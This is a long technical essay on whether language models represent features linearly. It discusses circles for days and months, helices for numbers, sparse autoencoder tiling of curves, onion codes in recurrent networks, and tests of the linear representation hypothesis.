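Engels and colleagues used the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders to search for irreducible features. They grouped latents whose decoder directions had high cosine similarity and reconstructed the activations from one group at a time. They then examined each reconstruction along its principal components, the directions in which the points vary most.

Engels and colleagues found circles in GPT-2 small for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order. These three groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 on a score that combined the two indices. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components, because the first measured how strongly the feature was present. They therefore describe the whole shape as a cone.

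Next they tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Days correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Random guessing (expected) | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the task, so a circle in the activations is no proof that the model calculates with it.

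For the other two models, Engels and colleagues trained a linear probe to map activations onto a circle. They then moved the activation to a different day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The plane is therefore nearly sufficient for the task. Because the averaging also removed any other information about the day, the experiment doesn't show that the model normally depends on the plane alone.

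A further experiment set activations to points all over the plane, both inside and outside the circle. In layer 5 of Mistral 7B, the model's answer depended on the point's angle. If the model used only one direction, its answers would have formed parallel stripes across the plane, so this is good evidence that it uses both dimensions.

The plane that the autoencoder found also worked. Using it at layer 8 put the target day's score an average of 2.01 above the original answer's, compared with 2.58 for a probe trained directly on the activations. When Engels and colleagues used the same two planes at layer 6, the autoencoder's gave a lead of 2.32, while the probe's had almost no effect. This suggests that the autoencoder's plane is more stable across layers than the probe's.

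Engels and colleagues also tested phrases for times within a day. In layer 30 of Mistral, "very late on Monday" lay closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday" did. We would expect this if the circle represents time, but not if it is only a compact way to store seven labels.

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) examines the Mistral circles in three dimensions instead of two. The loops also bend up and down along the third component, so they look like flat circles partly because of the viewing angle.

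### Why a model might bend a line

A helix combines a circle with a straight line. According to Lee and colleagues, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found numbers arranged in a spiral of this kind in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B when the models added two-digit numbers. A simple helix for the number $n$ would be

$$\left(\tfrac{n}{100},\; \cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{10},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{10}\right).$$

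The first coordinate gives the size of the number and the other two give its last digit, so 27 and 37 lie at the same angle but at different heights. A model could compare sizes along the first coordinate and add last digits by rotating in the plane of the other two, but a line or a circle alone would not allow both.

Modell and colleagues offer a more general explanation. A dot product can read only certain functions of a stored value, and the shape of the curve determines which ones. Suppose a value $z$ can be 0, 0.5 or 1. If the model stores it along a line, one threshold can separate high values from low ones, but not the middle value from the other two. If the model stores $(z, z^2)$ instead, the read-out direction $(4, -4)$ gives

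$$4z - 4z^2 = 0,\; 1,\; 0.$$

Bending the line lets the next layer read off "in the middle" in a single step. The same applies to a question such as "was this song released in the 1960s?" This extends the efficiency argument for linear features. Both arguments are plausible working hypotheses, but neither shows that training works this way.

*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* applied this idea to Gurnee and Tegmark's release dates and places. Its Manifold Probe searches for every smooth function of the date that a linear read-out can predict. In layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, the most readable function was almost exactly the date, which agrees with Gurnee and Tegmark. Other functions were also readable, including five that roughly picked out individual decades, with $R^2$ between 0.34 and 0.44. For places in the United States, many of the functions picked out single states,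 which fits Gurnee and Tegmark's suspicion that the model locates places by reference points.

The same paper reports steering along the date curve in three dimensions. Adding the vector for a target year to the activation at the end of a title made the model more likely to complete the release date with a year close to the target. The effect peaked at layer 8 or layer 14, depending on the decade of the work, and disappeared by layer 20. The paper doesn't compare this with steering along a straight date direction, so it doesn't show whether the model needs the extra dimensions.

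Modell and colleagues also prove that if the cosine similarity between nearby values falls smoothly as the values move apart, the length of the curve between two values is proportional to the distance between the values themselves. In GPT-2 small, the years were in nearly perfect order along their curve, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but they weren't evenly spaced. A logarithmic scale, $\log(2019 - \text{year})$, fitted much better, with a correlation of 0.99 between distance along the curve and distance on the scale. On that scale, the step from 1990 to 1999 is almost five times as long as the step from 1900 to 1909. Modell and colleagues chose this scale after the even one had failed, and 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, so the fit still needs to be tested on another model.

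The most detailed account of a model computing with curves is Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line in fixed-width text. The model receives only tokens, so it has to work out how many characters the line already contains. Gurnee and colleagues found that it adds up the token lengths and represents the total as a position on a curve in a few dimensions. Attention heads then "twist" the curve to estimate how much room is left. Later the model places its estimates at right angles to one another, so a linear boundary can separate the cases where it should break the line from those where it shouldn't. Interventions supported this account. Gurnee and colleagues also found character sequences that disrupted the count, which they compare to visual illusions.

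In this account, linear read-out applies at the end of the computation, after several steps have reshaped the curve. Gurnee and colleagues also found that families of sparse features divide the curve into short stretches. They compare these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location.

### How a dictionary covers a circle

The circle of seven days shows why an autoencoder may divide up a curve like this. A ReLU latent can't be negative, so one way to cover the plane is with four latents pointing along $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. Another is to give each day a latent of its own, with

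$$f_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{a_j \cdot x - 0.62}{0.38}\right),$$

where $a_j$ is the position of day $j$. The latent is 1 on its own day. On the neighbouring days, the dot product is 0.62 and the offset reduces the latent to zero. Both dictionaries reconstruct every day perfectly, so only the sparsity penalty separates them. The table uses a penalty weight of 0.1, as in the earlier example.

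| Dictionary | Active latents | Average loss | Largest positive overlap | Overlap bound $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four latents along the axes | 1 or 2 | 0.127 | 0 | 1 |
| One latent per day | 1 | 0.100 | 0.62 | 0.90 |

Training therefore favours seven latents over four, although the plane has only two dimensions. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) reports the same tendency in autoencoders trained on every point of a circle. The loss fell slightly from 4 latents to 8, and again from 8 to 24, with each latent covering a shorter arc. If 24 latents are evenly spaced, neighbouring directions are 15 degrees apart and overlap by 0.97, and this overlap approaches 1 as the number of latents grows.

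Both dictionaries for the week violate bounded interference as defined at the start, but both read each day correctly. The dictionary with one latent per day succeeds because an activation normally contains only one day. If an activation contained both Monday and Wednesday, this dictionary would read it mainly as Tuesday, which is the same failure as in the pentagon.

If the circle is one feature, the overlap between latents inside its plane isn't interference between features. The bound should then apply only between the subspaces of different features. Engels and colleagues require

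$$|u \cdot v| \le \delta$$

for every unit vector $u$ in one subspace and every unit vector $v$ in another. This is stricter than limiting the overlaps between their axes. If each axis of one plane overlaps each axis of another by $\mu$, the diagonals of the two planes overlap by $2\mu$. For subspaces with $d_1$ and $d_2$ dimensions, the largest overlap can reach $\mu\sqrt{d_1 d_2}$, so allowing features more dimensions requires smaller overlaps between their axes.

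To use the revised bound, an experimenter must also know which latents belong to the same feature before measuring interference. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is difficult. The paper distinguishes two ways latents can represent a curve. They capture it when the same small set of latents spans the curve's subspace and is active everywhere on the curve, and they tile it when different latents cover different stretches.

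They prove that an idealised decoder captures a curve in $k$ dimensions if it reconstructs the curve well, $k$ of the dictionary's directions span the curve's subspace, and every two directions in the dictionary overlap by less than $1/(2k-1)$. For a plane, that limit is 1/3. But a ReLU autoencoder's latents can't be negative, so it needs at least three directions to cover a circle centred on the origin. By the Welch bound, at least two of any three directions in a plane overlap by 0.5 or more, so the autoencoder can't satisfy the condition for such a circle.

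If the cone that Engels and colleagues describe is narrow enough, with sides at most 35 degrees from its axis, it fits into the corner where three perpendicular coordinates are all positive. Three latents could then cover it with no overlap, but most days would need all three, which the sparsity penalty discourages.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and examined curves for properties such as temperature, colour, days and years. None of the autoencoders captured the curves compactly. Adding latents kept improving the reconstruction of a curve well beyond the number of dimensions the curve occupied. The latents covered overlapping stretches of the curve and many were partly redundant, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. No single latent represented the year. In most autoencoders, some latents responded to its last digit, becoming active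 every ten years, and others carried information about the decade.

This makes latents harder to label. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* repeated part of the line-length study on open models and again found latents that each responded most strongly at one position in the line and less on either side. A language model's labels for these latents often missed their role in counting.

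Bhalla and colleagues also found that similarity between decoder directions was a poor guide to which latents belonged together. Latents at different points on a curve can point in very different directions. On the circle of days, Monday's direction overlaps Tuesday's by 0.62 but Thursday's by $-0.90$. Grouping latents by which tended to be active together and which tended not to be worked better. The comparison covered only three latents for each of three properties, but it suggests one reason why Engels and colleagues, who grouped latents by direction, found few features they could interpret. Using activity patterns, Bhalla and colleagues found a curve they hadn't been looking for, which tracked the degree of measurement error in scientific text.

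### Whether curves use up the dictionary

If an autoencoder can always lower its loss by dividing a common curve more finely, it might spend its latents on that curve and never learn rarer features. Michaud and colleagues turn this into a model of how latents are shared out. They assume that the $i$-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that covering a feature with $n$ latents leaves a loss proportional to $n^{-\beta}$. A small $\beta$ means that extra latents continue to help for a long time. With $N$ latents in total, the number of features that receive at least one latent grows as

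$$D(N) \propto \begin{cases} N & \text{if } \alpha < \beta, \\ N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)} & \text{if } \beta < \alpha. \end{cases}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times larger would learn only five times as many features. One curved feature can be enough to severely limit how many features an autoencoder learns. In a simulation where the most common feature was a curve and all the others were simple directions, an autoencoder with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features.

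It is unclear whether this happens in practice, because nobody knows $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for a real model. Michaud and colleagues measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05 for spheres with six to eight dimensions. To estimate $\alpha$, they measured how quickly the activation frequencies of latents fall off in Gemma Scope, a set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. They found slopes of $-0.57$ and $-0.74$, which they take to suggest an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But under their formula the slope should equal $-(1+\alpha)$, so these slopes would imply a negative $\alpha$, which is outside the range their model covers.

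The best argument against the problem comes from another experiment by Michaud and colleagues. Their spheres had been hollow, so every point had the same length. When they let the length vary between 0.5 and 2, extra latents stopped helping once there were about two per dimension. The week example shows why, because the offset in the seven-latent dictionary works only for days of strength 1. At strength 0.5, Monday's reading falls below the threshold and its latent stays at zero. At strength 2, Monday's latent rises to 3.7 instead of 2, and Tuesday's and Sunday's latents also become active. The four latents along the axes need no offset, so they reconstruct Monday correctly at any strength.

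The cones in GPT-2 suggest that real features vary in strength, which favours the harmless case. Yet Bhalla and colleagues found curves in Llama spread over many more latents than their dimensions would require, so real autoencoders don't learn the compact solution either. Michaud and colleagues looked for finely divided curves by checking whether latents in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary had neighbours pointing in almost the same direction. Few did, and in the one autoencoder where they inspected the closest pairs, the neighbours were latents that never became active. This is evidence against very fine division, but the check could miss latents that each cover a longer stretch of a curve.

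### Whether a plane still counts as linear

Defenders of the linear representation hypothesis can reply that two linear coordinates, the cosine and sine of an angle, describe any point on a circle. Olah's definition, which requires features to add and to scale with their intensity, already allows features with several dimensions. For example, a stronger mention of Monday can lengthen the Monday vector, which can still add to the vectors for other features. Engels and colleagues accept this, and say that their features are linear in that they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and non-linear only in that the subspace has more than one dimension.

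The reply describes the equation correctly, but it makes the hypothesis empty unless the number of dimensions is limited, because the whole activation could be called a single feature with $d$ dimensions. The same problem arises for individual features. Any seven points fit into a flat space of at most six dimensions, so finding the seven days in a six-dimensional subspace would reveal nothing about the model. Finding them in a plane is informative, because seven arbitrary vectors would almost never lie in one. For 100 separate years, the limit is 99 dimensions, so a curve that fits into three or four is a substantial finding.

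The wider hypothesis is therefore non-trivial if each feature needs far fewer dimensions than it has values, few features are active at once, and their subspaces barely overlap. Because it holds that features add, it also predicts that the plane for days of the week should be the same in a French contract as in an English poem. None of the circles and curves conflicts with additivity, but representations that aren't sums of parts at all would be a more serious challenge.

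But under this reply, each direction no longer has its own meaning. The cosine and sine of the day aren't properties a person would name, and rotating the axes of the plane gives another pair that works just as well. The two are also not independent, since their squares always add up to 1, but the theory of Tang and colleagues assumes independent features. Lee and colleagues count circles and spirals as counterexamples to the strong version of the hypothesis, which says that every feature a network uses is a linear direction. An auditor who goes through a dictionary one latent at a time relies on something close to that version, so the wider hypothesis could be true without justifying the audit.

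### Testing how many dimensions a feature needs

An accurate probe can't show whether a particular feature has one dimension or several. In Llama 2, a single direction predicts release dates well even though the dates also lie along a curve. An experiment could test this by moving an activation along the curve's other dimensions while keeping the probe's predicted date constant. If the model's answers stayed the same, one dimension would be enough to describe how the model uses dates in that task. Otherwise, the model would also be using information outside that dimension.

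A property with a few separate values, such as the day of the week, might be represented by a circle or by separate features that happen to share a plane. To help distinguish the two, an experimenter could fit a circle to six days and predict where the seventh should be. The missing day should fall in the gap if the days form a cycle, but there would be no reason to expect it there if they are seven unrelated features. Intermediate times provide a similar test, and Mistral's positions for "very early" and "very late" favour the circle.

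The weights of the next layer could provide stronger evidence. A model that calculates with the circle should apply the same rotation whenever it adds two days to a day of the week, while a model that treats the days as separate features could use a different rule for each. Which of these happens may depend on the model and the task. GPT-2, for example, has the circle but can't do the arithmetic.

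## The view that some features are not linear, and the doubt that the hypothesis can be tested

The circles and curves in the previous section still fit a looser hypothesis, in which a feature can have a few dimensions instead of one. Some critics go further and describe codes in which no direction or plane isolates the feature. They also doubt that the hypothesis is precise enough for an experiment to refute it.

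### Strong and weak versions

In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) distinguishes two versions of the claim that networks represent features as directions. The strong version is that all the features a network uses are directions, and the weak version is that at least some are. Smith considered the weak version well supported and the strong version probably false. In a later review of the post, Smith wrote that the strong version is wrong and that the post should have been explicit about this.

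A researcher exploring a model needs only the weak version, because one well-understood direction is useful however the rest of the model works. An audit of every feature requires the strong version, and people must also be able to understand each direction in isolation. Smith treats this second requirement as a separate assumption, because a network could store a loop counter as a single direction that makes sense only to someone who knows the procedure it controls.

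Smith takes one argument against the strong version from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a system can follow a rule without storing the rule anywhere. The chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because a search through many continuations gave that move a higher expected value, and no part of the program has to contain the reasons for the choice. Smith would be fairly surprised to find such a search inside a language model's weights, so the example shows only that this kind of knowledge is possible. It doesn't show that anything a network stores is non-linear. But an auditor who reads a list of a model's features could miss a goal, because the model might pursue one that isn't on the list.

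Better evidence against the strong version would be something that a network demonstrably stores and uses, but not as a direction.

### Onion codes

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) report such a case in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They studied gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read one token at a time and store all their information about earlier tokens in a single activation. The networks had to repeat a sequence of up to nine tokens, drawn at random from 30 symbols, and received each token they produced as their next input. Networks with 48 to 1,024 dimensions all solved the task, with average accuracies of 95% or more.

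A network that gave every combination of token and position its own direction would need 270 directions. The smallest networks apparently gave each token one direction and marked its position by the length of the vector. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off one token before it can read the next. They also built a toy version, in which each token's vector is 0.4 times as long as it would be one position earlier:

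$$x = e_1 + 0.4\,e_2 + 0.4^2\,e_3 + \cdots$$

Here $e_j$ is the direction of the token at position $j$. The factor is below 0.5 so that each token outweighs all later tokens combined.

Suppose there are only two tokens, $A = (1, 0)$ and $B = (0, 1)$. The sequence ABA gives the activation $(1.16, 0.4)$. The first coordinate is larger, so the first token is A. Subtracting $A$ leaves $(0.16, 0.4)$, so the next token is B. Subtracting $0.4B$ leaves $(0.16, 0)$, so the last token is A. The table lists all three-token sequences by their first coordinate.

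| Sequence | Activation |
|---|---|
| AAA | (1.56, 0) |
| AAB | (1.40, 0.16) |
| ABA | (1.16, 0.40) |
| ABB | (1.00, 0.56) |
| BAA | (0.56, 1.00) |
| BAB | (0.40, 1.16) |
| BBA | (0.16, 1.40) |
| BBB | (0, 1.56) |

All eight activations lie on one straight line, so any dot product that distinguishes them puts them in the table's order or its reverse. The first letter changes only once down the table, so a single threshold can decode it. The second letter changes three times and the third changes in every row, so no single threshold can decode either. Changing the second token moves the activation along the same line as changing the first, but a shorter distance, so no subspace isolates the second position.

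To test the trained networks, Csordás and colleagues edited the activation after the last input token and checked whether the network produced the edited sequence. For the linear edit, they learned a rotation of the activation and assigned each rotated coordinate to at most one position. They then replaced a position's coordinates with those from another sequence, and repeated the test with pairs of neighbouring tokens instead of single tokens. For the onion edit, they subtracted the old token's vector from the new token's vector, scaled the difference by a factor that depended on the position, and added the result to the activation.

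| Dimensions | Linear edit, single tokens | Linear edit, pairs | Onion edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The onion edit also works in the largest networks, which do keep the positions in separate subspaces, so its success alone doesn't establish an onion code. The failure of linear edits in the small networks is stronger evidence, and a control makes it unlikely that a weak editing method caused that failure. Csordás and colleagues trained other networks with 64 dimensions that did not receive their own output, and so could not peel off tokens. In those networks, linear edits of pairs worked 95% of the time and a linear probe was 89% accurate. In the ordinary networks of the same size, the linear probe was 1% accurate and a neural network probe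 was 4% accurate.

Greater flexibility does not explain why the onion edit outperformed the linear edit. At 64 dimensions, the onion edit has 2,176 learned parameters, while the linear edit's rotation matrix alone has 4,096 entries. The onion edit's accuracy fell to 21% without the learned decay in the scaling.

Whether the onion code refutes linear representation depends on the definition. The toy activation is a sum of fixed directions multiplied by numbers, as in the formula of Elhage and colleagues. But "A in position 1" and "A in position 2" have the same direction, so the overlap bound $\mu$ is 1 and no read-out direction can separate them. A linear method therefore cannot read the code, which fits the finding of Garg and colleagues that linear accessibility is a stronger requirement than linear representation. The code also departs from Olah's condition on scaling, because a longer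 vector here means an earlier position rather than a more intense feature.

A sparse autoencoder would probably miss much of such a code. In the toy version, the ninth token's vector has length $0.4^8$, or about 0.0007, so omitting it adds less than a millionth to the squared error.

Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, but they suspect that similar codes could arise there because a language model has an enormous number of features and a relatively small residual stream. However, a GRU must store the whole sequence in one activation, while a transformer can use attention to read the activations of earlier tokens. An onion code also suits only tasks that retrieve items in a fixed order, and GRUs with enough dimensions used separate subspaces instead. The experiment is good evidence that the strong version does not hold for all neural networks, but it does not settle whether it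 holds for language models.

### Centroid codes

Walker and colleagues (2025) looked for features in the way a network responds to its input. A network built from ReLUs is piecewise linear, so while the same neurons stay active, each output changes at a fixed rate with each input coordinate. The Jacobian is the table of these rates, with one row for each output. The sum of its rows is a vector called the centroid, as *GrokAlign* (2025) explains.

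The earlier example of a value $z$ that can be 0, 0.5 or 1 shows what a centroid can add. Let one part of a network compute

$$f(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(z - 0.25) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z - 0.75).$$

The outputs are 0, 0.25 and 0.5, so no threshold on $z$ or on $f(z)$ separates the middle value from the other two. With one input and one output, the centroid is the slope of $f$, which is 0, 1 and 0 at the three values, so a threshold on the slope does separate the middle value. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) builds on this idea and treats features as directions in the space of centroids.

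Lee and colleagues list Walker's results as counterexamples to the linear representation hypothesis. The results concern handwritten digits in the image model DINOv2 and the token "an" in GPT-2 Large, both in the final layer. But a feature may be linear both among centroids and among activations, so finding it in one space doesn't rule out finding it in the other. Also, in the example, the next layer receives the output, 0.25, but not the slope. The centroid describes how that part of the network responds rather than giving a value that later layers can use.

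### A thousand animals and fifty attributes

Another objection is that the activation is not a single sparse sum of features, even if every feature has a direction that a dot product can read. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, illustrates this with an imaginary model that represents a thousand animals and fifty attributes, such as size and furriness. Each animal's vector is a weighted sum of the attribute vectors. Some parts of the model read the animal directions, for instance to look up facts about elephants, while others read the attribute directions to infer, say, that a furry animal may cause trouble for people with allergies.

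A version with two attributes and four animals can be worked by hand. The first coordinate is size and the second is fur, with negative values meaning small and bare. One neuron reads the elephant direction and applies a ReLU, and another part of the network reads the fur coordinate.

| Animal | Activation | Elephant neuron | Fur reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Elephant | (0.8, −0.6) | 1 | −0.6 |
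| Mouse | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0 | 0.6 |
| Tortoise | (−0.6, −0.8) | 0 | −0.8 |

The elephant's activation is 1 times the elephant direction, and it is also 0.8 times the size direction minus 0.6 times the fur direction. Each description is complete, so adding the two gives twice the activation. A dictionary containing both sets of directions could halve the weights in each description, but then the elephant latent would be 0.5 while the network's neuron is 1.

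Now suppose the model represents an elephant with a thick coat by adding one unit of fur, which gives $(0.8, 0.4)$. Suppose also that the dictionary has eight latents, one for each of the four animals and one each for large, small, furry and bare. Several pairs of these latents reconstruct the activation perfectly.

| Description | Active latents | Sum of latent values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 elephant + 1 furry | 2 | 2.0 |
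| 0.8 large + 0.4 furry | 2 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 bear + 0.4 elephant | 2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 large + 0.5 bear | 2 | 1.0 |

Counting active latents can't decide between describing the activation as "elephant" plus "fur" and describing it as "bear" at half strength plus "large". The sparsity penalty favours the second description, although the model built the activation from "elephant" and "fur".

The example exaggerates the confusion because it has only two dimensions. In a fifty-dimensional space, an attribute would typically overlap an animal by about $1/\sqrt{50}$, or 0.14, so the elephant would remain easy to read. The choice of dictionary would still affect how the network looks to a researcher. A circuit that reads fur appears to have a thousand separate connections if the dictionary consists of animals, while looking up a fact about elephants appears to involve all fifty attributes if it consists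 of attributes.

One reply is that the attributes are the real features and "elephant" is only a name for a combination of them. Smith describes a similar case, in which a model stores three colours and three shapes, but an autoencoder with spare latents learns the nine combinations instead of the six attributes. But if a neuron responds only to elephants, a list of attributes leaves out what that neuron does. A better reply is that a real model may have a label direction for each animal, separate from the directions for its attributes. The model would need this label to distinguish an elephant from a rabbit with the same attributes, and a dictionary could then recover both labels and attributes.

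Bushnaq's case is a thought experiment, so it can't show how common the problem is. *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from Apollo Research, argues more broadly that methods that use only activations tend to find patterns in the activations instead of the features the model's computations use. A reply in the comments concedes that this argument isn't conclusive. Bushnaq suggests starting from the weights by splitting the computation into simple circuits and seeing which directions they read and write.

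### A version that no result can refute

Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the term "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Many of the papers they reviewed assume the hypothesis to justify a linear method, without testing it for the features in question.

The weak version gives little support to such an assumption. It claims only that some features are linear, so one good example is enough to make it true, and a defender can dismiss any number of failures by saying that those features weren't among the "some". It also doesn't predict whether the next feature will be linear, or whether a result from one model will hold in its successor.

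A defender can also save the hypothesis by redefining the feature, as researchers did when they replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours" in Othello-GPT. An intervention supported the new labels in that case, but without such a test, redefining the feature only protects the hypothesis from being refuted.

Lee and colleagues therefore propose to test one feature at a time. The researcher must first specify the model, the location within it, a distribution $D$ of inputs, the feature's correct value $y(s)$ for each input $s$, a measure of error $\ell$, and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. If $x(s)$ is the activation, the model represents the feature linearly when some matrix $W$ and offset $c$ satisfy

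$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}\Big[\ell\big(W x(s) + c,\; y(s)\big)\Big] \le \varepsilon.$$

They call this the formation of a representation. The further claim that the model uses the representation requires that a specified intervention on the activation change the model's output as a change in the feature would.

In the GRU example, we take the location to be the activation after the last input token, the inputs to be random sequences of up to nine tokens, and the feature to be the sequence itself. We measure the error as the share of wrong answers and set $\varepsilon$ at 0.15.

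| Network | Linear probe error | Formation | Linear edit, single tokens | Linear edit, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 dimensions, receives its own output | 0.99 | No | 0% | 1% |
| 64 dimensions, does not receive it | 0.11 | Yes | 37% | 95% |
| 1,024 dimensions, receives its own output | 0.01 | Yes | 100% | 100% |

The same feature is linear in one network and not in another, and a general claim about neural networks would obscure this difference. In the middle row, the answer about use depends on whether the intervention targets single tokens or pairs. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.10, that network would also fail the test of formation, so researchers need to choose the tolerance before they see the results.

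Some results satisfy the definition but are still uninformative. If there are no more distinct activations than dimensions, a linear map can usually assign them any values. For example, a test on seven fixed activations for the days of the week, in a layer with 4,096 dimensions, would pass regardless of what the model stored. The definition also accepts the earlier curve $(z, z^2)$, because it requires only that a linear method can read the feature.

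A result about one feature can't justify using a dictionary, which requires most of the features in a layer to be linear. Without a complete list of features, researchers can't draw a random sample to estimate the share that is linear.

### Why researchers keep a linear constraint

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows a problem with accounting for non-linear features by searching for codes of any kind. The paper studies causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. The researcher chooses a variable in the algorithm, copies the corresponding part of the activation from a run on one input into a run on another, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

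To find that part, the researcher trains an invertible map that converts the activation into new coordinates, swaps some of them and converts the result back. The map is usually a rotation, which assumes that each variable has its own linear subspace. Sutter and colleagues prove that with no restriction on the map, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, under these assumptions:

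- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- Every layer has activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, each activation then identifies its input, so an unrestricted map can work like a lookup table. It can look up the answer the algorithm would give and return an activation that makes the network produce that answer. The match would then reflect what the map has learned, regardless of what the network does.

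Their experiments show that training can find such maps. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then says that Kristi gave something to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm proposed for this task has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to models of every size when their weights were still random. They also matched it, less accurately, to the two smallest models after training, which never learned the task.

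The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. A complex non-linear map was nearly perfect throughout training, even before the model could do the task. A linear map became accurate only as the model did, so its accuracy was better evidence of what the model had learned.

This is a good reason to restrict the map, but it isn't evidence that networks store everything linearly. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to read the result as support for the linear representation hypothesis, but say they cannot justify that intuition formally. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the map itself may have learned part of the task. They recommend using a linear map when there is independent reason to think the feature is linear.

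Researchers can also use other restrictions to test non-linear codes without allowing every possible map. One is to test the map on sentences with names absent from its training data, where the non-linear map failed to generalise. Another is to limit what can be learned, as in the onion edit, which allowed only one specific departure from separate subspaces and had few parameters to learn.

### What would count against each version

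The disputes become easier to settle once each claim has a result that would refute it.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Every feature in every neural network is a direction | One feature that a network uses but stores in another form, such as token positions in the small GRUs |
| Every feature in a language model has its own direction or small subspace | A feature that the model uses, that linear methods cannot isolate, and that a narrowly specified non-linear edit can control |
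| Some features are directions | In practice nothing, since researchers already have convincing examples |
| One model represents one named feature linearly | The best linear probe has an error above $\varepsilon$ on new inputs |
| The model uses that representation | The probe is accurate, but the specified intervention fails to change the output as predicted |
| One sparse sum contains all the features that a layer's readers use | Circuits read both a set of directions and weighted sums of the same directions, as in the animal example |

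Defenders of the hypothesis can reasonably give up its strong version, that all features are linear. Smith, who worked on sparse autoencoders, thinks the autoencoders can be useful for exploring a model if some features are linear and the model stores them in superposition. This weaker assumption is enough to justify using them to search for examples of worrying behaviour, but not to prove that there are none.

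A version of the hypothesis stronger than "some features are linear" also predicts that if a network has one true set of features, a wide enough and well-tuned autoencoder should converge on it. As of the 2024 post, Smith knew of no evidence that this happens, even in toy models.

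## Whether features stored linearly can be read out linearly

The onion code in the previous section is a sum of fixed directions multiplied by numbers, yet no dot product recovers the later tokens. A network can therefore store features linearly even when no linear method can read them out. This also happens in much simpler cases, and reading features linearly can require far more dimensions than storing them. How many more depends on how many features are active at once and on whether the read-out must work for every possible input or only for most.

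### Two features in one dimension

Take the earlier opposite pair, in which two independent features share one dimension with directions $+1$ and $-1$. Each has value 1 with probability $p$ and is otherwise zero, and the activation is $x = z_1 - z_2$. A ReLU reads both correctly unless they occur together, which happens with probability $p^2$. Each feature has variance $p(1-p)$, so the share of the variance that the read-out explains is

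$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The best linear estimate of $z_1$ is $p + x/2$. When only feature 2 is present, the estimate is $p - 0.5$ instead of zero. A flatter slope would reduce that error but also shrink the estimate when feature 1 is present. Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear read-out explains half the variance, however rare the features are.

| Probability of each feature | ReLU read-out | Best linear read-out |
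|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) calls this non-linear superposition, meaning that some decoder recovers the feature to within a chosen tolerance but no linear decoder does. A researcher relying on a linear probe here might conclude that the network had half lost a feature that a single ReLU can read almost perfectly.

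The value of one half is an instance of a general limit. If $m$ features are independent and have equal variance, a linear read-out from $d$ dimensions explains at most $d/m$ of the variance on average, because a linear map through $d$ dimensions can preserve at most $d$ independent quantities. This limit follows from an error bound that Shi and colleagues derive.

### Linear representation and linear accessibility

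Garg and colleagues give the two properties separate definitions. Linear representation is the familiar sum $x = \sum_i z_i a_i$. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a read-out direction $b_i$ with

$$|b_i \cdot x - z_i| < \varepsilon$$

for every input in a specified set. They use the set of all inputs with at most $k$ active features and values between $-1$ and $1$. Steering relies on representation, because adding $a_i$ must have the same effect as more of feature $i$. Probes rely on accessibility, as do neurons in the next layer. A sparse autoencoder relies on both, since its decoder adds up directions and its encoder takes dot products.

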